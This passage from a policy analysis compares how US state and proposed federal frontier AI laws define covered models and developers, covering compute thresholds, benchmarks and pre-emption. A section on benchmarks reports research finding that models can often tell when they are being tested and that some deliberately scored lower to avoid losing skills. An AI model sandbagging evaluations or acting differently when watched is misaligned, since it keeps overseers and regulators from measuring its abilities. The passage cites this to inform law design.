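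| AI research, lower threshold | Equals a very good mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |

The lower weapons thresholds are fairly similar but hard to compare. If OpenAI and Anthropic tested the same model, they might both find that access to it raised the share of beginners who completed a harmless practice task from 10 to 20 percent. OpenAI would then have to decide whether this help was "meaningful" and Anthropic whether it was "significant", and nothing required them to agree. The choice of baseline can also change the answer. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline excluded any help people could get from more recent AI models. A company that compared its new model with its rivals' latest ones might find that it gave no additional help.

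The thresholds for AI research are impossible to compare properly, because each company measured its models against its own staff.

OpenAI's framework also focused on much larger disasters than California's SB 53 does. It aimed to prevent "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53 sets the bar at more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model could fall below thresholds designed for the larger harm and still pose a catastrophic risk under the statute, so a company with such a framework may need to add lower thresholds to comply.

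If these thresholds determined coverage, each company would in effect choose whether the law applied to it. The problem is smaller when the law only requires companies it already covers to set them. Developers may still protect the public to different degrees, but they cannot escape the law by setting a lenient threshold, and anyone can compare their published frameworks. The Working Group hoped that industry frameworks might lead to agreement on which risks to track and how to measure them, ideally with outside auditors keeping the standards consistent.

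### Unstable scores and models that recognise tests

A legislature could make thresholds uniform by writing a benchmark score into the statute, but models outgrow benchmarks quickly. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had solved an average of 12 percent of the problems on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. It reported 94.6 percent for GPT-5 on the 2025 examination in August 2025, and 100 percent for GPT-5.2 that December. A 50 percent threshold set in the summer of 2024 would have covered the leading models within months and some small, cheap ones soon afterwards. Once the best models all score close to 100 percent, the test can no longer be used to rank them.

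Tests of dangerous knowledge are more relevant to catastrophic harm, but improving models surpass their thresholds too. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents difficult questions about solving practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. A law covering every model that beat the experts would have applied to o3 in April 2025. The result is worrying, but it doesn't show that a beginner with o3 could grow a virus, because laboratory work also takes practice, equipment and materials.

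When a model scores close to a legal cut-off, chance can decide whether the law covers it. Suppose a statute covers models that answer at least 27 of 30 questions correctly, and a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each one right. If the questions are independent, the model will be covered on about 65 percent of test runs and exempt on the rest.

The developer's choices about how to test a model affect the result even more. A model that solves a hard problem on 10 percent of attempts has an 88 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. A statute would have to specify the number of attempts, the time allowed and the software tools available, or companies would pick the conditions that gave the result they wanted.

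Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to identify which came from tests. A model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

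A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but some models have scored lower when given a reason to. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which models received an arithmetic test and a document explaining that developers would remove the arithmetic skills of any model that scored above 50 percent. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored lower than when the document gave them a reason to do well. The researchers designed the situation to make low scores attractive, so the result doesn't show how common this behaviour is. But a law that imposed restrictions above a certain score would create a similar situation, and the developer would also have a reason to welcome a low score.

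A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one, because a model can more easily score below its ability than above it. A law can allow for this by placing the burden on the developer to rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic took a similar approach in May 2025, applying stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's lower weapons threshold. The EU's presumption and SB 1047's abandoned safety determination also place the burden on the developer.

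### Compute first, capability second

These problems strengthen the case for using compute as a first filter and assessing capability later. The Working Group also thought that compute thresholds might work best this way, if legislators used them at all.

A two-stage law identifies a dangerous model only if the model meets the compute threshold and the capability assessment then detects the danger. Suppose 80 percent of dangerous models meet the threshold, and the assessment detects 90 percent of those. The law would then identify 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, of all dangerous models. A perfect assessment would raise this share only to 80 percent, because models below the threshold do not have to be assessed. Lowering the threshold to cover 95 percent of dangerous models would raise the share to about 86 percent with the original 90 percent detection rate, but developers would have to test more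 harmless models.

The state laws add a filter between the two stages by requiring only large frontier developers to assess catastrophic capabilities. If a tenth of the dangerous models above the compute threshold came from smaller companies, the 72 percent would fall to about 65 percent. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the calculation gives a reason to focus more on which developers the filters leave out than on small improvements to the tests.

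SB 53's second stage also has limited consequences. A harmless result doesn't end coverage, and the company's own framework determines the mitigations for a dangerous one.

California could lower its compute threshold, exempt developers from the heavier duties if they prove that a model is harmless, and let officials designate dangerous models below the threshold, much as the EU does. The law's coverage would then more closely match how dangerous models are. But officials would have to be able to tell a sound capability test from a weak one. Under the present definition, they need only a compute total and the developer's revenue for the previous year.

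## Keeping definitions current and consistent

The compute and revenue thresholds in the state laws are fixed numbers, but AI models and the companies that build them change every year. California's lawmakers twice considered letting officials adjust the coverage tests by regulation, but in the end kept that power for the legislature.

SB 1047 would have let a state agency update its definition of a covered model. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. Lawmakers later replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The committee's staff listed this change among the amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, although the Attorney General could presumably have used the power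 to cover fewer companies as well as more.

| Law or bill | Who can change the coverage test | How |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency | By regulation |
| SB 53, earlier version | The Attorney General | By regulation |
| SB 53 as enacted | The legislature | By passing a bill, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology |
| New York's RAISE Act | The legislature | By passing a bill, with recommendations from a new state office from 2028 |
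| EU AI Act | The European Commission | By a legal act that the European Parliament or the member states can block |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) | An official in the Commerce Department | By regulation, but only upwards |

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations to implement the RAISE Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, these may include additional reporting or publication requirements. The office probably can't change the thresholds themselves, because a regulation ordinarily cannot contradict the statute that authorizes it. From January 2028, it must report to the governor and legislature on critical safety incidents, and it can recommend updates to the Act in those reports.

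Illinois also wrote the thresholds into its Act. The law firm Wilson Sonsini does not mention any agency power to change them, though the Act lets developers rely on certain federal standards in place of some of its requirements.

The European Commission has the most freedom to update its threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

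### California's first review

The California Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027. The state's register of agency reports showed nothing filed under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* on August 7, 2026. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. Its privacy notice allows it to publish all the responses under the submitters' names, but it had published none on its review page while still collecting them.

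The statute requires the department to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not those of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. The department could therefore adjust all three without affecting the state's conclusion that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion. New York's office, by contrast, can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act.

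The statute also gives the department a goal for each definition. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and "frontier developer" to developers that are themselves at the frontier. These goals favour raising the compute threshold as ordinary models pass it. The department would find it harder to justify lowering the threshold to cover older or smaller models that remain dangerous. But it could recommend a lower number if the best models began to need less compute, since those models would still be at the frontier.

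The term "large frontier developer" should apply to "well-resourced frontier developers". A laboratory can be well resourced without much revenue, so the department could recommend a test based on spending without going beyond its instructions.

If the department recommends a new threshold at the end of 2026 and the legislature passes it in 2027, the change would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, it would fall by a factor of almost six over those 19 months. The legislature could also ignore the recommendation, because the section on the review does not require it to respond.

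### A fixed number or an adjustable one

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thinks SB 53's arrangement is tolerable for a state but would be inadequate for a federal law. Many state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can probably update a definition when they need to. Congress may take years to amend a law even when its members broadly agree. The group therefore argues that a federal law must let an agency adjust which models and developers the law covers and which incidents developers must report.

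The argument is persuasive about Congress but somewhat optimistic about the states. A legislature that passes hundreds of bills a year still has to choose to spend time on this one, and companies that the change would newly cover can lobby against it. An agency with a duty to revise the number at least has to make a decision, though agencies can be slow too. The states' 10^26 figure began as an interim number that President Biden's order required the Commerce Department to replace.

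Letting only legislators change a threshold makes the law more predictable. A developer planning a six-month training run needs to know that the law won't change halfway through. Legislators also vote in public, so voters can see who exempted a company. In California, giving the Attorney General the power to change the threshold would have been especially awkward, because the official who sues companies under the law would also have decided which companies it covered.

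Lowering a threshold, unlike raising it, can make a company a frontier developer because of a model it trained years earlier. The state definitions cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. If a regulator reduced the threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations in 2028, a company that trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and had built nothing since would become a frontier developer. The regulator could exempt models trained before the change, but that would also exempt older models that might still be dangerous.

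The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, avoids this problem by letting a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise but not lower the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

This one-way power fits poorly with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best separates models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that don't, and must account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could guide a beginner through making a pathogen in 2029, the Under Secretary would have to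 wait for Congress to lower the threshold.

On a strict reading, the instructions could never support a lower threshold, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, like the states', covers only frontier models. A better clause would let the official raise or lower the threshold within limits set by Congress, and would describe the danger itself instead of using the defined term "catastrophic risk".

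### How closely the states match

The coverage tests match almost exactly, and other states have borrowed them. Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, includes whistleblower protections that use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, as Wilson Sonsini notes. Utah's HB 286, a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, also used them. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

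The Utah bill also applied those thresholds to child protection. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access. A state can therefore use California's coverage test and still add duties for everyday chatbots.

The small differences between the three enacted laws are mostly in the surrounding definitions. New York defines "person" to include groups acting together and exempts academic research at its universities. Illinois does not count research access as deployment, and its definitions of catastrophic risk and property don't exclude a fall in share prices. The duties differ more, even where the definitions agree. For example, only Illinois requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format.

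States can also interpret the same wording differently. None of the laws defines "loss of control", so its interpretation is left to each state's officials and courts. New York's office might settle the meaning by regulation. The California emergency office's conclusion about the Hugging Face intrusion would not bind New York if something similar happened after the RAISE Act takes effect. A developer might then have to report an incident in New York but not in California, even though both states use the same definition.

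### Why companies and sponsors want one definition

With a shared coverage test, a developer doesn't have to calculate its compute in three ways and possibly get three different answers. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, worries that states will define AI products differently (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He argued that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and could lead some services to withdraw from a state.

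The argument about small businesses is stronger for AI law in general than for these laws, whose heavier duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. It also covers all state AI laws, so it doesn't show what a common definition of a frontier model is worth.

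Sponsors have a political reason to copy one another: Congress has a weaker case for stopping states that already agree on whom to regulate. Fiefia, who co-chairs a national task force of state lawmakers on AI, acknowledged the concern about a patchwork of state laws but said that was "why we're coming together". However, copying also spreads drafting mistakes, as when Illinois copied California's faulty sentence on voluntary incident reports.

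### When one state moves alone

The states will keep a common definition only if their legislatures change it together. Suppose one developer has trained a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and another has used 4 × 10^26, and California changes its compute threshold in 2028 while New York and Illinois keep theirs. Depending on the new threshold, either model could meet the compute test in some of these states but not others.

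| California's threshold | Developer with 7 × 10^25 | Developer with 4 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10^26 | Covered in none of the three states | Covered in all three |
| Falls to 5 × 10^25 | Covered in California only | Covered in all three |
| Rises to 10^27 | Covered in none | Covered in New York and Illinois |

A single state can therefore extend regulation to more companies, but it can't free a company that operates nationally from regulation. If California lowered its threshold, the smaller developer would have to publish a transparency report on its website, where people in every state could read it, but its incident reports would go only to California. If California raised its threshold, the larger developer would still have to publish and report under the other two laws, so it would save little work.

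The same is true of the revenue threshold. If California raised its threshold to $1 billion, a frontier developer with $700 million in revenue would still count as a large frontier developer in New York and Illinois. A state that thinks the current definition is too broad therefore has reason to persuade the others before acting, while one that thinks it is too narrow can act first if federal law permits.

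### Bills in Congress

Congress could impose one definition by passing a law that pre-empts, or displaces, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan then proposed a shorter ban in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released on June 4, 2026. Section 121 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

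That wording would probably have suspended most of the three frontier laws, because they impose duties on developers based on the models they train. It would have been less likely to affect a law on how a bank uses a model. Twelve days later, 203 state legislators asked Congress to drop the ban. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent among them. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later called three years "a lifetime in AI".

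Obernolte and Trahan reworked part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23. The bill uses the states' compute threshold and their figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but several of its other definitions differ:

| Point | State laws | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help "that is not publicly available" with those weapons or cyber weapons |
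| Theft of model weights | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Reportable without any injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Reportable without any injury |
| Affiliates | Companies linked by direct or indirect control | Companies linked by control "through an intermediary" |

The bill is stricter than the state laws on incidents. Under it, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion, because a loss of control would be enough to require a report. The bill's reference to cyber weapons would also cover some attacks that a person directs, which the state definitions omit.

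The wording on weapons could be a problem because a developer could argue that its model's help is publicly available if a rival's public assistant already gives the same help. The bill excludes other foundation models as public sources in a separate exception for information, but it doesn't repeat that limit in the weapons wording. The definition of an affiliate has a more obvious flaw because, read literally, it covers a parent company that owns a developer through a subsidiary but not one that owns the developer directly.

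Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this section targets. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, protections for minors, and rules for businesses and people that use AI.

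The word "new" makes the effect on existing laws uncertain. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law takes effect, which would leave the three statutes in force. But the sponsors named those statutes as targets, so they presumably meant any obligation beyond the federal ones. Whistleblower protection is not among the three listed subjects, so California's and Illinois's protections would probably remain in force.

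Trahan has since changed course. On November 19 she released a summary of a new version in which federal law would set only a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. As of November 29 she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so she would have to introduce the new version as a fresh bill.

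A federal minimum would let California and New York keep lower thresholds than Congress chose, so it would not guarantee the single definition that companies want. Someone would also have to decide which law is "more protective" when each covers a company the other omits, as can happen when one law tests revenue and the other tests spending. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would be easier than ranking them as a whole, but a company might then have to follow a mix of state and federal rules.

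*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's proposed bill would use the states' figures for casualties and damage, which have become the default in American proposals.

None of the speakers on a December 1 panel that Keith covered predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. Schruers expected some movement. Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass such a law in that time, and Alan Butler, who runs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), did not expect a president to sign one.

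### Executive action

The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws without a statute. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, the president told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast reported that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law.

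None of this changes a state's definition of a frontier model. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and a lawsuit succeeds only if a court finds that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The Justice Department joined a suit over Colorado's law, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled. In July, the law firm Wilson Sonsini knew of no federal challenge to California's or New York's frontier law, and thought Illinois's might be more open to one because of its audit requirement.

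In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill unfixable. The bill used the same thresholds as California's law, but sharing a definition did not protect it from federal opposition.

### Following a federal definition

If a definition is "adopted in a federal law or regulation", California's Department of Technology must align the recommendations in its yearly review with it, to the extent that this is consistent with SB 53's purposes. A bill that has not passed doesn't count. The classified benchmarks under President Trump's June 2026 order probably don't either, because an agency's secret test is neither a law nor a regulation.

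The FRONTIER Act would define a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending over that period would meet this definition but not California's present one. If Congress passed the Act, the department would probably have to recommend a test that covers such a laboratory, since a federal spending test fits the aim of covering well-resourced developers. If the Under Secretary later raised the federal compute threshold to 10^27, the department would have to decide whether following the change would leave out models that SB 53 was meant to cover. The duty to align applies only to the department's recommendation, which the legislature could reject.

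The states' safe harbours do not change the definitions, but let a covered developer meet a state duty by complying with a designated federal standard. In California and New York, they apply only to incident reporting. Illinois's version is broader, according to Wilson Sonsini, because a qualifying federal standard must also match the state's requirements on catastrophic risk assessment and independent audits. That makes it harder to use, since a federal rule that dealt only with incident reports might qualify in California and New York but would not in Illinois.

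An Illinois developer would first declare that it intended to rely on the designated standard. The state would then treat the developer as compliant only to the extent that it met that standard, and any failure to meet it would violate the Illinois Act. If the developer skipped a federally required audit and no federal official acted, the Illinois attorney general could still sue.

The safe harbour would work less well for a company that counts as large only under state law. A conglomerate with $40 billion in revenue and $200 million in AI spending would need an audit in Illinois but not under the FRONTIER Act. It might claim to comply with the federal standard, which requires no audit from it. Illinois could prevent this by accepting the federal standard only from developers that carry out the federal audit.
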